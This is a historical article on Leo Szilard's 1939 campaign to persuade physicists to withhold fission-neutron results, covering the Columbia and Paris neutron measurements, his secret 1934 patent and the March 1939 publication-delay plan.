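# The 1939 campaign among physicists to keep nuclear fission research secret

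## Fission, chain reactions and the neutron measurements of early 1939

In the spring of 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist in New York, tried to persuade physicists in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark to stop publishing results relevant to a nuclear chain reaction. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused and the attempt collapsed in April, but by mid-1940 American physicists were running their own voluntary censorship. The historian Weart reconstructed the episode in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), using private papers and interviews.

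Szilard wanted to keep out of print only the measurements of the neutrons that a uranium nucleus releases when it splits. Everyone in the field already knew that uranium splits.

### A discovery in plain view

Atomic nuclei are made up of protons, which carry a positive electric charge, and neutrons, which carry none. A nucleus therefore does not repel neutrons, which makes them good projectiles. In the 1930s several laboratories fired them at uranium, the heaviest element then known, expecting to make even heavier elements. In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, found barium instead, which is little more than half as heavy as uranium.

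Lise Meitner, Hahn's former colleague, then in exile in Sweden, worked out the explanation with her nephew Otto Frisch. They pictured the nucleus as a drop of liquid. Something like surface tension holds the drop together, while the electric repulsion between its protons pushes it apart. In uranium the two nearly cancel, so one extra neutron can stretch the drop until it breaks into two smaller ones, which fly apart. Frisch took the name "fission" from the biology of dividing cells. Each fission releases about 200 million electronvolts of energy. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) point out in *Nuclear Fission* that the most energetic chemical reactions yield only a few electronvolts.

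The discovery of fission was never secret. A review from Bell Laboratories, *Nuclear Fission* (1940), dates the first publication to 6 January 1939. Meitner and Frisch (1939) explained the result in *Disintegration of Uranium by Neutrons*, which appeared in the British weekly *Nature* on 11 February, when the news was already weeks old. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had heard it from Frisch on 3 January, shortly before leaving for the United States. He hoped to keep quiet until the European papers appeared, so that their authors would get the credit, but the news got out at a Princeton journal club on 16 January. Ten days later Bohr and Enrico Fermi, the Italian neutron physicist who had just moved to Columbia University in New York, announced it at a conference in Washington. The timeline in the American Institute of Physics' *nuclear fission* places Harold Urey, Hans Bethe, Gregory Breit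 and Edward Teller in the audience.

Newspapers then reported the discovery of fission. Luis Alvarez, a physicist at Berkeley, read about it in the *San Francisco Chronicle* while having his hair cut and ran out before the barber had finished.

John Dunning of Columbia did consider secrecy. On 27 January, two nights after his team detected fission, he wrote in a laboratory notebook that the group had agreed to keep the matter quiet because of its international implications. But Bohr and Fermi had addressed the Washington meeting the day before. Badash and colleagues conclude that there was no chance of suppressing the news by then. That seems right, since the discovery came from Berlin and Germany was the country that most worried the refugees.

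### Why everything turned on neutrons per fission

Splitting one nucleus releases a great deal of energy for a single atom, but too little to notice in daily life. Useful power or an explosion requires fissions that cause more fissions. Neutrons trigger fission, so the natural question was whether a splitting nucleus also releases them.

Physicists had good reason to suspect that fission released neutrons. Heavy nuclei contain more neutrons for each proton than medium-sized ones do. A uranium nucleus that has just absorbed a neutron has 92 protons and 144 neutrons. If it splits into barium (56 protons) and krypton (36 protons), it has 12 more neutrons than the heaviest stable forms of those two elements, which hold 82 and 50. The fragments might throw some of the extra neutrons out at once, but they could also reduce the surplus by beta decay, in which a neutron turns into a proton and the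 nucleus emits an electron. Herbert Anderson, then a graduate student working with Fermi, recalled in *The Legacy of Fermi and Szilard* (1974) that nothing known at the time guaranteed any neutrons, and stressed that someone had to observe and count them.

The count mattered because of a simple product. Physicists write *k* for the multiplication factor, the number of new fissions that each fission causes on average:

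*k* = neutrons per fission × the chance that a neutron causes another fission

The process sustains itself as a chain reaction if *k* is at least 1 and dies out if *k* is lower. A chain reaction therefore requires the chance that a neutron splits another nucleus to be at least 1 divided by the number of neutrons per fission. That minimum is 50% with 2 neutrons per fission, 40% with 2.5 and about 29% with 3.5.

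Those percentages are hard to reach because neutrons can be lost in many ways. A neutron can escape through the surface of the uranium, though a larger lump loses a smaller share this way. A uranium nucleus can absorb it without splitting, and impurities or other material in the apparatus can absorb it too. A difference of one neutron per fission therefore changes how much loss a chain reaction can tolerate.

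A chain reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if *k* is above 1. If *k* is 0.9, 1,000 initial fissions cause 900 more, then 810, then 729, for a total of 10,000 before the reaction stops. If *k* is 2, one fission leads to 2, then 4, then 8. A kilogram of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that turned out to matter most, contains about 2.6 × 10²⁴ atoms (1,000 grams, divided by 235 grams per mole, times 6.02 × 10²³ atoms per mole). Since 2⁸¹ is about 2.4 × 10²⁴, about 81 doublings are enough to split them all. Fewer than 1% of the atoms have split seven doublings before the end, so the last few doublings release nearly all of the energy. At 200 million electronvolts per fission, the total is roughly equal to the energy of 20,000 tons of TNT. A real device would blow itself apart before the last doublings were complete, but the calculation shows why the possibility of a chain reaction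 alarmed anyone who took it seriously.

Szilard had thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1933, years before anyone knew of a nucleus that could sustain one. In early 1939 uranium was the candidate, but physicists did not yet know how many neutrons each fission released.

### Finding new neutrons among the old ones

Measuring that number was difficult because an experimenter has to flood uranium with neutrons to split it, and then pick out the few new ones. Nesvizhevsky and Villain (2017), in *The discovery of the neutron and its consequences (1930–1940)*, quote a paper from the time that lists possible ways to tell them apart. The new neutrons might differ from the original ones in where they appear, when they appear, or how much energy they have. Different laboratories relied on different ones of these differences.

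The Paris group of Joliot-Curie, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski looked for fission neutrons by measuring how far neutrons travelled from a source. They put the source in the middle of a large volume of liquid and compared a solution containing uranium with one that contained none. Hydrogen in the water slows neutrons until they move about as fast as the surrounding molecules, and physicists call these slowed neutrons "thermal". Neutrons from fission start out with more energy than those from a weak source and travel further before they slow down, so a surplus of neutrons far from the source in the uranium solution is a sign of fission neutrons.

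Anderson, Fermi and Szilard (1939), in *Neutron Production and Absorption in Uranium*, describe how such an experiment gives a relative measure of the total number of thermal neutrons in the tank. The experimenter measures their density at various distances *r* along one line from the source. Because a thin shell of liquid at distance *r* has a volume proportional to *r*², adding up *r*² times the density from the centre outwards gives a figure proportional to the total. Uranium would lower this total if it only absorbed neutrons and raise it if it emitted more than it absorbed.

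The first Paris note, published in *Nature* in March 1939, established that fission releases neutrons but did not yet give the number per fission. It appeared in the issue of 18 March, judging by the dates of the weekly issues of 11 February and 22 April. Weart dates the note to 16 March, but that was a Thursday, and *Nature* came out on Saturdays. An American press release about the result was dated 16 March.

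Few laboratories could have done this work, which required a strong radioactive source, some ingenuity, and an interest in chain reactions. Both the French and Fermi assumed that physicists everywhere were racing towards the same result, but according to Weart, only one other group, at Columbia, was carrying out a similar experiment.

### The two Columbia experiments

Two teams at Columbia worked on the problem, on different floors of the same building. One of them, made up of Fermi and the graduate students Anderson and H. B. Hanstein, used a tank of water much as the Paris group did. Their neutrons came from a mixture of radon and beryllium. Szilard noticed that this source produced rather energetic neutrons, which can knock a second neutron out of a nucleus without splitting it, so some of the surplus neutrons might not have come from fission. He offered the team a source of less energetic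 neutrons. Fermi did not think the objection serious but agreed that Szilard's source would leave less room for doubt, and the team repeated the measurements with it. Anderson recalled that uranium still gave out more neutrons than it absorbed.

Szilard built the lower-energy neutron source from a beryllium cylinder sent from Oxford and a gram of radium, which he had rented with money borrowed from a friend. Gamma rays from the radium knock neutrons out of the beryllium, and these "photoneutrons" have little energy. Szilard and Walter Zinn, who already had suitable detectors, used the source in an experiment that identified fission neutrons by their higher energy.

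Szilard and Zinn (1939) describe their experiment in *Instantaneous Emission of Fast Neutrons in the Interaction of Slow Neutrons*. Paraffin wax around the source slowed the photoneutrons further. Next to it stood a box holding 2,300 grams of uranium oxide, and a chamber full of helium served as the detector. A fast neutron that hits a helium nucleus sends it recoiling through the gas, leaving a trail of charge that shows up as a pulse on an oscilloscope. A slow neutron does not hit hard enough to produce such a pulse. To control which neutrons reached the uranium, they used a sheet of cadmium half a millimetre thick, which absorbs thermal neutrons and lets fast ones pass. The chamber gave about 50 pulses a minute without the sheet around the uranium and about 5 with it. The other 45 evidently came from the uranium turning slow neutrons into fast ones. Szilard and Zinn also ran control experiments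 with lead in place of the uranium.

They needed a longer chain of estimates to get from pulses to neutrons per fission. They replaced the helium chamber with one lined with 25 square centimetres of uranium oxide and counted about 45 fissions a minute. Fission fragments can escape only from a thin surface layer, which they took to be 0.005 grams per square centimetre, or about 0.13 grams over the whole lining. Scaling up to the 2,300 grams in the box gives about 800,000 fissions a minute. They then worked out what share of the emitted neutrons should have struck a helium nucleus in the chamber, and arrived at about two neutrons per fission.

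They called it a rough estimate. The chance that a neutron strikes a helium nucleus varies a good deal with the neutron's energy in the range that mattered, so they had to assume an average. They regarded only the order of magnitude as established, one neutron per fission rather than a tenth or ten. Their letter is dated 16 March 1939, and *Physical Review* printed it on 15 April with the one by Anderson, Fermi and Hanstein. The two teams' results agreed. Weart reports the Columbia group's overall estimate as about two neutrons per fission, which made a chain reaction look barely possible.

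### The neutrons that came late

A third American laboratory, at the Carnegie Institution in Washington, had detected neutrons from uranium before any of these papers appeared. Richard Roberts and colleagues found that uranium keeps emitting neutrons after the bombardment stops, with a period of about 12 seconds. This was easy to mistake for the same discovery, and a press release in February added to the confusion.

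Delayed neutrons come from a different process. Some fragments of a split nucleus emit a neutron only after beta decay, so these neutrons appear over seconds, at a rate set by the decay. They make up less than 1% of the neutrons from uranium-235 fission, which is far too few to matter directly for *k*. Even if every one caused a new fission, they alone would give a *k* below 0.03.

Szilard and Zinn checked whether the fast neutrons came out at once or after a delay. They exposed the uranium to slow neutrons, quickly pulled the radium out of the beryllium to shut off the source, and watched the screen for 15 seconds. They did this 50 times, for more than 12 minutes in all, and saw two pulses, which may not have come from neutrons. At the rate they had measured with the source in place, they would have seen more than 500. Their detector could have missed slower delayed neutrons, and their conclusion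 allowed for this. But the fast neutrons that could carry a chain reaction clearly came out at once, or at least within a second.

Delayed neutrons did turn out to be useful in reactors, where their delay makes the power change slowly enough for people and machinery to control it.

### Two neutrons, or three and a half

On 7 April the Paris group sent *Nature* a second note, which appeared on 22 April. Unlike the first, it gave a figure of between three and four neutrons per fission. Nesvizhevsky and Villain quote the Paris value as 3.5 ± 0.7 and today's as 2.41 (the commonly quoted figure is about 2.5). Columbia's rough estimate of two was therefore too low and the Paris figure too high. Columbia was somewhat closer, but the Paris figure was more encouraging for anyone who hoped to build a reactor. By May Halban was writing about how to control one. In *Control of the Chain Reaction involved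 in Fission of the Uranium Nucleus*, Adler and von Halban (1939) took the number of neutrons to be high enough for a self-perpetuating reaction to seem possible, and discussed the danger that a system rich in uranium might explode.

The disagreement arose partly because the effect was so small. In the second Paris experiment, uranium raised the total number of neutrons by only about 5%. The method assumes that neutrons spread evenly in every direction from the source, and Anderson and colleagues warned that slight departures from this could give a misleading result when the difference is so small.

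That summer they built a version that didn't need this assumption. They filled a tank with 540 litres of manganese sulphate solution and stood 52 long cans in it around the neutron source. In some runs the cans were empty, and in others they held a total of about 200 kilograms of uranium oxide. Neutrons make manganese radioactive. After each run the team stirred the solution so that one sample would give the average for the entire tank, then measured the sample's radioactivity. It was about 10% higher with uranium than without.

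Suppose the source emits 100 neutrons. The solution absorbs all 100 when the cans are empty and 110 when they contain uranium. A separate measurement showed that the uranium itself absorbs about 50 as thermal neutrons, which brings the total to 160. The source supplied only 100 of these, so the uranium must have supplied the other 60, or 1.2 for each thermal neutron it absorbed. The team raised this figure to perhaps 1.5 because uranium also absorbs some neutrons before they slow to thermal speed, and emits none when it does.

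But 1.5 neutrons per neutron absorbed can't be compared directly with 3.5 neutrons per fission, because uranium often absorbs a neutron without splitting. If 60% of the absorbed neutrons cause a fission, 1.5 per absorption is the same as 2.5 per fission. If only 43% do, it is the same as 3.5. A tank experiment yields the number per absorption, and converting it to a number per fission requires a separate estimate of that percentage. The percentage depends on cross-sections, which measure how readily a nucleus captures a neutron or splits when one strikes it. Physicists knew these only crudely in the spring of 1939, and an error in them could account for the whole gap between the modern value and the Paris one.

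The two quantities are easy to confuse. The typescript *Balance of Emission and Absorption of Neutrons by Uranium* lists the Paris and Columbia figures side by side but keeps their units distinct. The US Department of Energy's short online biography *Leo Szilard* states that both Columbia teams and the French found about two neutrons for each neutron absorbed, which matches neither figure.

For a reactor, the number of neutrons per absorption matters more. At 1.5, two out of every three neutrons must be absorbed by uranium as thermal neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. The moderator, the material that slows the neutrons, must therefore absorb few of them, but the hydrogen in water absorbs quite a lot. Anderson and colleagues saw that using less water would not simply solve this, because with less hydrogen the neutrons slow down less efficiently and uranium captures more of them on the way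 without splitting. An intermediate mixture would be best, but they could not tell whether even that would sustain a chain reaction. Water did turn out to absorb too many neutrons, and they moved on to graphite.

A figure of two or three neutrons per fission suggested that a chain reaction might be possible but did not establish it. *Enrico Fermi and the Physics and Engineering of a Nuclear Pile* (Esposito and Pisanti, 2008) reports that as late as 1941, trial stacks of uranium and graphite at Columbia showed that even an infinitely large stack would not sustain a chain reaction, mostly because of impurities in the graphite. Fermi's group first got the multiplication factor *k* above 1 in August 1942, after a delivery of very pure uranium oxide, and even then it reached only 1.04.

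### A bomb was a different problem

All of this work concerned ordinary uranium, which is about 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235, whose nucleus has three fewer neutrons. Bohr argued in February 1939, on theoretical grounds, that slow neutrons split only uranium-235. Uranium-238 mostly absorbs them. Ordinary uranium therefore needs a moderator to slow the neutrons, because slow neutrons are much more likely than fast ones to split the few uranium-235 nuclei.

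The need to slow neutrons is also why ordinary uranium can fuel a reactor but not a bomb. Slowing a neutron takes time, so each round of fissions lasts thousands of times longer than it would with fast neutrons. The material would heat up and break apart long before a large share of it had split. A nuclear weapon needs a material in which fast neutrons can sustain the reaction without a moderator, either plutonium or nearly pure uranium-235.

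In the spring of 1939, the physicists who thought about atomic bombs imagined using tons of natural uranium. Weart holds that nobody had yet seriously considered separating a substantial quantity of uranium-235. Anderson recalled 35 years later that Dunning's team at Columbia became interested in the isotope soon after March 1939, and he mentions the prospect of a bomb alongside this. The two accounts are compatible if the team was first interested in testing Bohr's idea and Anderson's mention of a bomb partly reflects hindsight. The two forms of uranium are very hard to separate because they are chemically almost identical and differ in weight by little more than 1%. Alfred Nier of the University of Minnesota did not separate enough to confirm that Bohr was right until 1940, and even then the sample was tiny.

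Plutonium was even further off, because no one had discovered it. When uranium-238 absorbs a neutron it becomes uranium-239, which decays with a half-life of about 23 minutes into neptunium, which in turn decays into plutonium. Plutonium splits readily and, because it is a different element, can be separated from uranium by ordinary chemistry. A reactor running on natural uranium produces it continuously. The physicists who measured neutrons in March and April 1939 did not know that a power reactor would also make material for bombs. In the spring of 1940, Louis Turner of Princeton worked out that uranium-238 could yield such an element. At about the same time, Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, in Britain, calculated that enough uranium-235 could be separated for a weapon.

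## Szilard's proposals for secrecy, 1933 to spring 1939

Szilard had been thinking about chain reactions for more than five years when the Columbia and Paris groups began counting neutrons. He left Germany in 1933, soon after Hitler took power, and moved to London. That September, according to the Department of Energy, he was crossing a street when he realised that an element which released more than one neutron for each one it absorbed might sustain a chain reaction, and perhaps make an atomic bomb possible. The story comes from his own later account, and historians dispute the exact date. He wrongly suspected that beryllium would work, and he was too little known among nuclear physicists to find support for a large research project.

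### The secret patent

Szilard applied in London for a patent on his idea for a nuclear chain reaction in June 1934. He added to the application in July, completed it in April 1935 and asked the Patent Office not to publish it. British law allowed an inventor to assign a weapons patent to the Crown and have the Crown keep it secret.

The historian Alex Wellerstein went through the text on his blog, *Restricted Data*, and found no bomb in it, and not really a reactor either. Nobody in 1934 knew that a nucleus could split, so Szilard had to imagine some other mechanism. He supposed that neutrons also existed in heavier forms, such as a double neutron, and that two reactions could feed each other:

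carbon-12 + double neutron → carbon-13 + neutron

beryllium-9 + neutron → beryllium-8 + double neutron

Each incoming particle produces exactly one outgoing particle. The multiplication factor *k* could therefore never exceed 1, and any loss would end the process. Wellerstein calculates that one round of the two reactions would release about 3.3 million electronvolts, roughly a sixtieth of the energy of a single fission.

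Szilard also listed a branching reaction, in which beryllium absorbs one neutron and releases two ordinary ones. Repeating this would multiply the neutrons, but each reaction uses up 1.67 million electronvolts. The two new neutrons therefore share less energy than the original one carried, and after a few rounds none has enough to continue. He described the heat exchanger and the turbine without knowing what the fuel would be. A claim he drafted in March 1934 and later removed came closer to the truth by naming uranium and thorium as possible fuels, but he chose them because they were radioactive and had no idea that they might split.

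Wellerstein thinks that people in 1934 had good reason to ignore Szilard's patent, which claimed processes that depended on speculative particles. A commenter under his post objected that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist in Britain, had proposed double neutrons in 1920. Wellerstein answered that speculating about such particles was different from claiming a patent on processes that depended on them. In his view, the patent still gave Szilard a head start, because he had already worked through what a chain reaction would need when the news of fission arrived.

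Historians disagree about why Szilard wanted the patent secret. Weart treats the secrecy as an attempt to control what others did with the idea, by the only means then open to a scientist. He quotes Szilard's warning to the British government about explosives many thousands of times more powerful than ordinary bombs. Byers (2002) writes in *Fermi and Szilard* that Szilard already foresaw the Second World War and feared that Nazi Germany might win it with such a weapon.

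Wellerstein disagrees. He told Katja Grace, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, that a secret military patent obliged security officials and technical experts to look closely at an idea, and that Szilard hoped they would then pay for research. Szilard was less worried about Germany in 1934 than in 1939, and did not expect a patent to stop anyone there. Grace was studying Szilard for MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises her conclusion that he may have wanted to hide the idea or to alert the military, and that the patent did neither.

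Szilard's dealings with the army fit both readings. On 27 September 1935 he visited the Research Department at Woolwich and explained his ideas to the Director of Radiological Research. On 8 October J. Coombes, the War Office's Director of Artillery, wrote to Szilard's representatives that the department saw no reason to keep the specification secret. The Admiralty took the patent instead and did keep it secret. Szilard may simply have been looking for a second audience after the army's refusal. But a sentence in his draft letter of June 1935 mentions both keeping the patents secret and organising the physicists, so secrecy was one of his aims by then at least.

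Szilard's patent stayed secret until 1949, although it would have been of no use to anyone building a bomb. The Ministry of Supply told him in June of that year that it saw no reason to keep the restrictions, and the Patent Office published the text in September.

### The 1935 proposal

In the summer of 1935 Szilard believed he was close to a result. He had noticed anomalies in his neutron experiments and had only just begun to see what they might mean. The Clarendon Laboratory in Oxford, directed by the physicist Frederick Lindemann, had also offered him a three-year post. In a letter to a Professor Singer, who he hoped might know a rich backer, Szilard put the chances of an industrial revolution in the near future at about fifty-fifty. He asked for roughly £1,000 a year for one or two years to pay two assistants and buy equipment.

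Szilard expected the military uses to come first. He told Singer that the essential question was whether physicists in America and England would take precautions about publishing anything in the "dangerous zone" at a time when precautions were bound to look premature. In the draft, he had called such precautions something like a conspiracy of the scientists in the field.

Szilard made Lindemann a more definite proposal. As Weart describes it, nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries would go on working at full speed but agree to share results from the dangerous zone only with each other. Szilard predicted, quite accurately, that people would think it too early to act until it was too late.

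According to Weart, the leading British physicists were unenthusiastic about Szilard's proposals partly because they thought his chain reaction was unworkable. They also suspected that he was taking out patents to make money, which violated a tradition of disinterested science. Secrecy was also alien to them. Even scientists who felt strongly responsible for the consequences of their discoveries believed secrecy would slow and corrupt science, because researchers would lose the open criticism of their colleagues.

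Szilard's critics were right about the physics. No mechanism he had in mind in 1935 could have worked, so his agreement would have imposed real burdens to guard against a danger that did not exist in that form. It is hard to blame anyone for turning it down. The suspicion about money was less fair, because in the same draft in which he wrote of a conspiracy, Szilard suggested giving the patents to a body that would spend any profits on constructive purposes.

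In July 1945 General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, wrote to Lindemann seeking evidence against Szilard. *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard* (Dannen, 1995) reproduces the reply. Lindemann wrote that Szilard had always had a bee in his bonnet about the international implications, and that he had not taken Szilard very seriously. He remembered a proposal from Oxford that scientists should agree not to help put chain reactions to lethal use. That pledge concerned weapons work, whereas the 1935 letter concerned publication. Szilard may have suggested both, or Lindemann may not have paid close attention.

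### Fission, and Fermi's answer

Szilard moved to the United States in January 1938 and gave up his Oxford post after the Munich crisis that autumn. He was still looking for an element that would work, and for a while he suspected indium, which seemed to have more radioactive forms than it should. He experimented on it for two weeks in Rochester, New York, and found an ordinary explanation. In his recollections, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, he says he then dropped the idea altogether. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent, because he could not make the process work.

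Hahn and Strassmann found barium the same month. Szilard heard about it in January from Eugene Wigner, a friend and fellow Hungarian who taught at Princeton. On 26 January he telegraphed the Admiralty to withdraw his letter and keep the patent in force.

Szilard thought at once that fission might release neutrons and that, if it did, the Germans must not find out. In a draft for a book, *America 1938 through November 1940*, he wrote that he wanted the laboratories in America, England and France that might think of looking for these neutrons to agree to keep the answer to themselves. Fermi and Joliot-Curie seemed most likely to look. But Szilard caught a cold in Princeton and spent a week or more in bed with a fever. Meanwhile, Fermi also had the idea that fission might release neutrons, and he talked about it at the Washington meeting. Szilard regarded the meeting as private, so he thought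 the secret was only partly lost.

When Szilard recovered, he asked Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia, to tell Fermi that the matter should stay secret. A few days later Rabi reported that Fermi had answered "Nuts!" Szilard and Rabi went to Fermi's office to ask why. Fermi said there was only a remote possibility that fission released neutrons and that a chain reaction could follow. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote if it meant they might die of it, and that he would get excited if he had pneumonia and a doctor gave him those odds of dying.

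Szilard later said that the line between him and Fermi was drawn that day. Both wanted to be conservative, which to Fermi meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction and to Szilard meant assuming that it would happen and taking precautions. Fermi's rule works well for a scientist deciding what to claim, who usually risks embarrassment by speaking too soon. Szilard was asking which mistake would be worse. The physicists would have kept quiet for a few months unnecessarily if fission turned out to release no neutrons. If it did release them and everyone had published, Germany would have had the same information as everyone else.

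Fermi knew of the danger. By one account that Weart cites, he had roughly calculated the size of the hole that a kilogram of exploding uranium would leave in Manhattan. But he doubted that a splitting nucleus would release enough neutrons for a chain reaction. Szilard thought a few months of silence would do little harm, but Fermi disagreed because he considered publication basic to scientific morality.

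In January 1939 Szilard and Fermi disagreed partly about physics, and an experiment could settle that part of the quarrel. Szilard had told Rabi that fission very likely released neutrons, while Fermi gave the whole chain of events one chance in ten. Byers, who knew both men when she was a student in Chicago, quotes Szilard's remark that they rarely disagreed about science, only about how to act with a war approaching. That may describe their later collaboration, but it does not quite fit this earlier dispute.

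### The letter of 2 February

In late January a telegram from Halban arrived at Columbia for George Placzek, a physicist who had just come from Paris. A secretary opened it by mistake, and Szilard learned that it read "JOLIOT'S EXPERIMENTS SECRET". He concluded that Placzek had seen a fission experiment in Paris and that Joliot-Curie wanted it kept quiet until he was ready to publish, as scientists often do. Weart shows that Placzek could not have seen one, because Joliot-Curie began his fission experiments only at the end of January, after Placzek had left. Nobody knows what Halban was referring to. But Szilard was right that the Paris group was working on fission, and he decided to write to Joliot-Curie.

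Szilard and Joliot-Curie had been in contact before. In November 1937 Joliot-Curie had offered Szilard the use of a new high-voltage tube in his laboratory for an experiment Szilard wanted to do. The new letter was a personal one. Szilard had no position at Columbia and gave his address as care of Liebowitz, the inventor who soon afterwards lent him the money for the radium.

Szilard's letter to Joliot-Curie of 2 February 1939 is oddly tentative. He said he was writing only because there was a remote possibility that he would have to send a cable in some weeks, and the letter would then help Joliot-Curie understand it. He called the letter a precaution and hoped it would prove unnecessary. If fission released more than one neutron, he wrote, a chain reaction would be possible, which might lead to bombs that would be "extremely dangerous in general and particularly in the hands of certain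 governments". He reported that physicists in America were discussing the subject widely but had so far kept it out of the newspapers. In the previous few days, some of them had talked about stopping publication in scientific journals and asking colleagues in England and France to consider doing the same. They had reached no conclusion, but he would cable if they took definite steps.

In the rest of the letter, Szilard told Joliot-Curie that everyone hoped fission would release no neutrons, or too few to matter. He wrote that Fermi was in charge of the work at Columbia and would perhaps be the first to get reliable results, but that he would be glad to hear from Joliot-Curie if he got them sooner. Szilard added that if Joliot-Curie thought some things should not be published, the Americans would take his opinion very seriously.

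Szilard did not ask Joliot-Curie in the letter to hold anything back. But in a note he later attached to a copy, he said he had suggested that Joliot-Curie collaborate in keeping any positive results secret, and in his recollections he says he told Joliot-Curie that nobody should publish if neutrons appeared. He certainly wanted this, but someone reading the letter in Paris would have learned only that a few people in New York were worried and undecided, and that more news might follow. Szilard also gave no hint of what the Paris group should do if it found neutrons before the cable came, and the cable did not go out until eight weeks later.

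The Paris group did not reply. On 4 February, two days after Szilard, Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie. He said he was trying to understand what happened in the fission of uranium, as he supposed every nuclear physics laboratory was, and asked for help for another Italian refugee scientist, but he did not mention secrecy. Weart thinks that this must have strengthened the impression that Szilard was acting on his own, and that the French had every reason to expect Fermi to publish first if they waited. This seems a fair reading, since Fermi was the better-known physicist and Szilard had named him as the man in charge.

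### Papers sent and held back

By the middle of March both Columbia teams had found neutrons, which settled the scientific part of the quarrel. Wigner came to New York and met in the office of George Pegram, a dean and the chairman of the physics department. He argued that the matter was too serious for a few physicists to handle and that they must inform the government. Wigner telephoned Charles Edison at the Navy Department, and Fermi went to Washington to address a committee there. Fermi described the possibilities with his usual caution, and nothing came of it. Ross Gunn, a Navy adviser in the audience, telephoned a colleague afterwards to ask who Fermi was and whether he was a Fascist.

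On 15 March, as the two teams were finishing their papers, German troops occupied Prague and what remained of the Czech lands. The physicists sent the papers to the *Physical Review* the next day. Szilard recalled that they asked the journal to delay publication briefly while they decided what to do.

Three days later Szilard met Fermi and Edward Teller in Washington. He and Teller argued against publication, which Fermi favored. After a long discussion Fermi said that this was a democracy, and that if the majority was against publishing he would go along with it. He agreed to have Pegram ask the journal to delay the papers indefinitely.

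Two of the three men at that meeting were Hungarian refugees who already agreed on secrecy. A vote at Columbia would have gone the other way. Szilard later learned that Rabi had been concerned about him because everyone else in the group opposed withholding the papers. Fermi could have insisted on asking the group but didn't, which suggests that he took Szilard's worry more seriously than his first answer implied, or perhaps that he was tired of arguing.

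The agreement broke down almost immediately. Before they left Washington, they heard that the first Paris note had appeared in *Nature*. Fermi thought there was no longer any secret to keep and wanted to publish everything.

Szilard disagreed because the crucial figure, the number of neutrons released per fission, was still unpublished. He also believed that the French would change their minds if everyone else stayed silent. Joliot-Curie would be at a disadvantage, since the other laboratories would read whatever he published while he would see nothing of theirs, and in the end he "would have to come around".

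The argument relied on the sharing of results among members, which had been part of Szilard's plan since 1935. A laboratory that stayed outside would lose access to those results. If members agreed only to withhold publication, an outside laboratory would have little reason to join, since it could keep publishing and collect the credit. Szilard was counting on Joliot-Curie to want the American results more than he wanted to publish first.

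Fermi was not persuaded, but he wanted to be fair, so they agreed to let Pegram decide. Others at Columbia told Pegram that trying to restrict publication was futile and a bad breach of scientific custom. Pegram took his time deciding, and the *Physical Review* went on holding the papers.

### The plan of 31 March

While Pegram deliberated, Szilard's friends looked for a better way to reach the physicists in Paris. Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian refugee physicist, was a close friend of Halban. He later recalled that they were very afraid of the Nazis and thought they had to try, though they knew the attempt was hopeless. On 31 March he and Szilard drafted a long telegram to Halban, which Weisskopf signed.

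They asked Halban to tell Joliot-Curie that other physicists had sent papers on the same subject to the *Physical Review* before the French note appeared, and had agreed to delay publication for the reasons in Szilard's February letter. They also asked whether Joliot-Curie would delay publishing his own further results. The other physicists' papers had in fact been sent two days before the French note appeared.

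The telegram also proposed a plan for all physicists to follow. A physicist with a new result would send a paper to a journal as usual. The journal would record the date it received the paper but would not print it until it was certain that no harm could follow. Meanwhile, the author would send copies of the manuscript to the cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark.

A physicist who keeps a discovery quiet normally risks losing the credit to someone who publishes first, and colleagues who don't know about the work cannot criticise it or build on it. Under this plan, the date of receipt would protect the credit, and private copies would let the people most able to use the work do both. Szilard had proposed the private circulation in 1935. Weart identifies the use of journals to certify priority as the new element, and it addressed the risk of losing credit, which mattered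 a great deal to people racing for the same result.

Szilard and Weisskopf also did not specify who would judge when the danger had passed, how another laboratory could join, or what the others would do if someone published anyway. A cable leaves little room for such details, but no fuller version of the plan existed for the French to consult.

The plan also needed the British journals, because other physicists could still publish in *Nature* the same results that the *Physical Review* held back. On the same day Weisskopf cabled Patrick Blackett, a leading physicist in Manchester, and asked whether he could get *Nature* and the *Proceedings of the Royal Society* to cooperate. Weisskopf justified the delay by citing "a remote but not negligible chance of grave misuse in Europe". Wigner wrote to Paul Dirac in Cambridge, enclosed Szilard's February letter, and asked him to support Blackett.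 He explained that the matter was rather urgent, and that physicists in America were very willing to cooperate but knew their interests would suffer if they held back alone.

### Who had agreed by early April

Weart's account and the surviving cables show quite different degrees of commitment:

| Person or group | Position in early April 1939 |
|---|---|
| Columbia group | Both papers on hold at the *Physical Review*; Fermi in favour of printing them; Pegram undecided |
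| Richard Roberts and Merle Tuve, Carnegie Institution, Washington | Promised to withhold future papers |
| Maurice Goldhaber, University of Illinois | Pledged to secrecy; Szilard wrote to him about the Columbia results |
| Ernest Lawrence, Berkeley | Probably heard of the plan on a visit to New York on 3 April; no known promise |
| John Tate, editor of the *Physical Review* | Took part in the plan |
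| Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft, Britain | Promised support |
| *Nature* and the Royal Society | Expected to cooperate |
| Niels Bohr | Agreed, with strong doubts |

Tate mattered more than any single laboratory, because nearly every important physics paper in the United States passed through his office. If someone Szilard and his friends didn't know submitted a paper on fission neutrons, Tate could put the author in touch with them. They had no such arrangement in Britain. Blackett cabled within days that he had passed the suggestion on and was waiting for a letter with the details. His reply was encouraging, but it only gave what he expected the journals to do, and their editors had not yet promised anything.

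Bohr was visiting the United States that spring, and Szilard, Teller, Weisskopf and Wigner went to talk to him. He strongly doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion. He also thought it would be difficult, if not impossible, to keep really important results from military experts, since the subject was already public. He agreed to take part anyway and drafted a letter telling his institute in Copenhagen that the Columbia group was organising cooperation among all the physics laboratories outside the dictatorships. He asked his colleagues, if they were doing any such work, to publish nothing until they had cabled him the results and received an answer.

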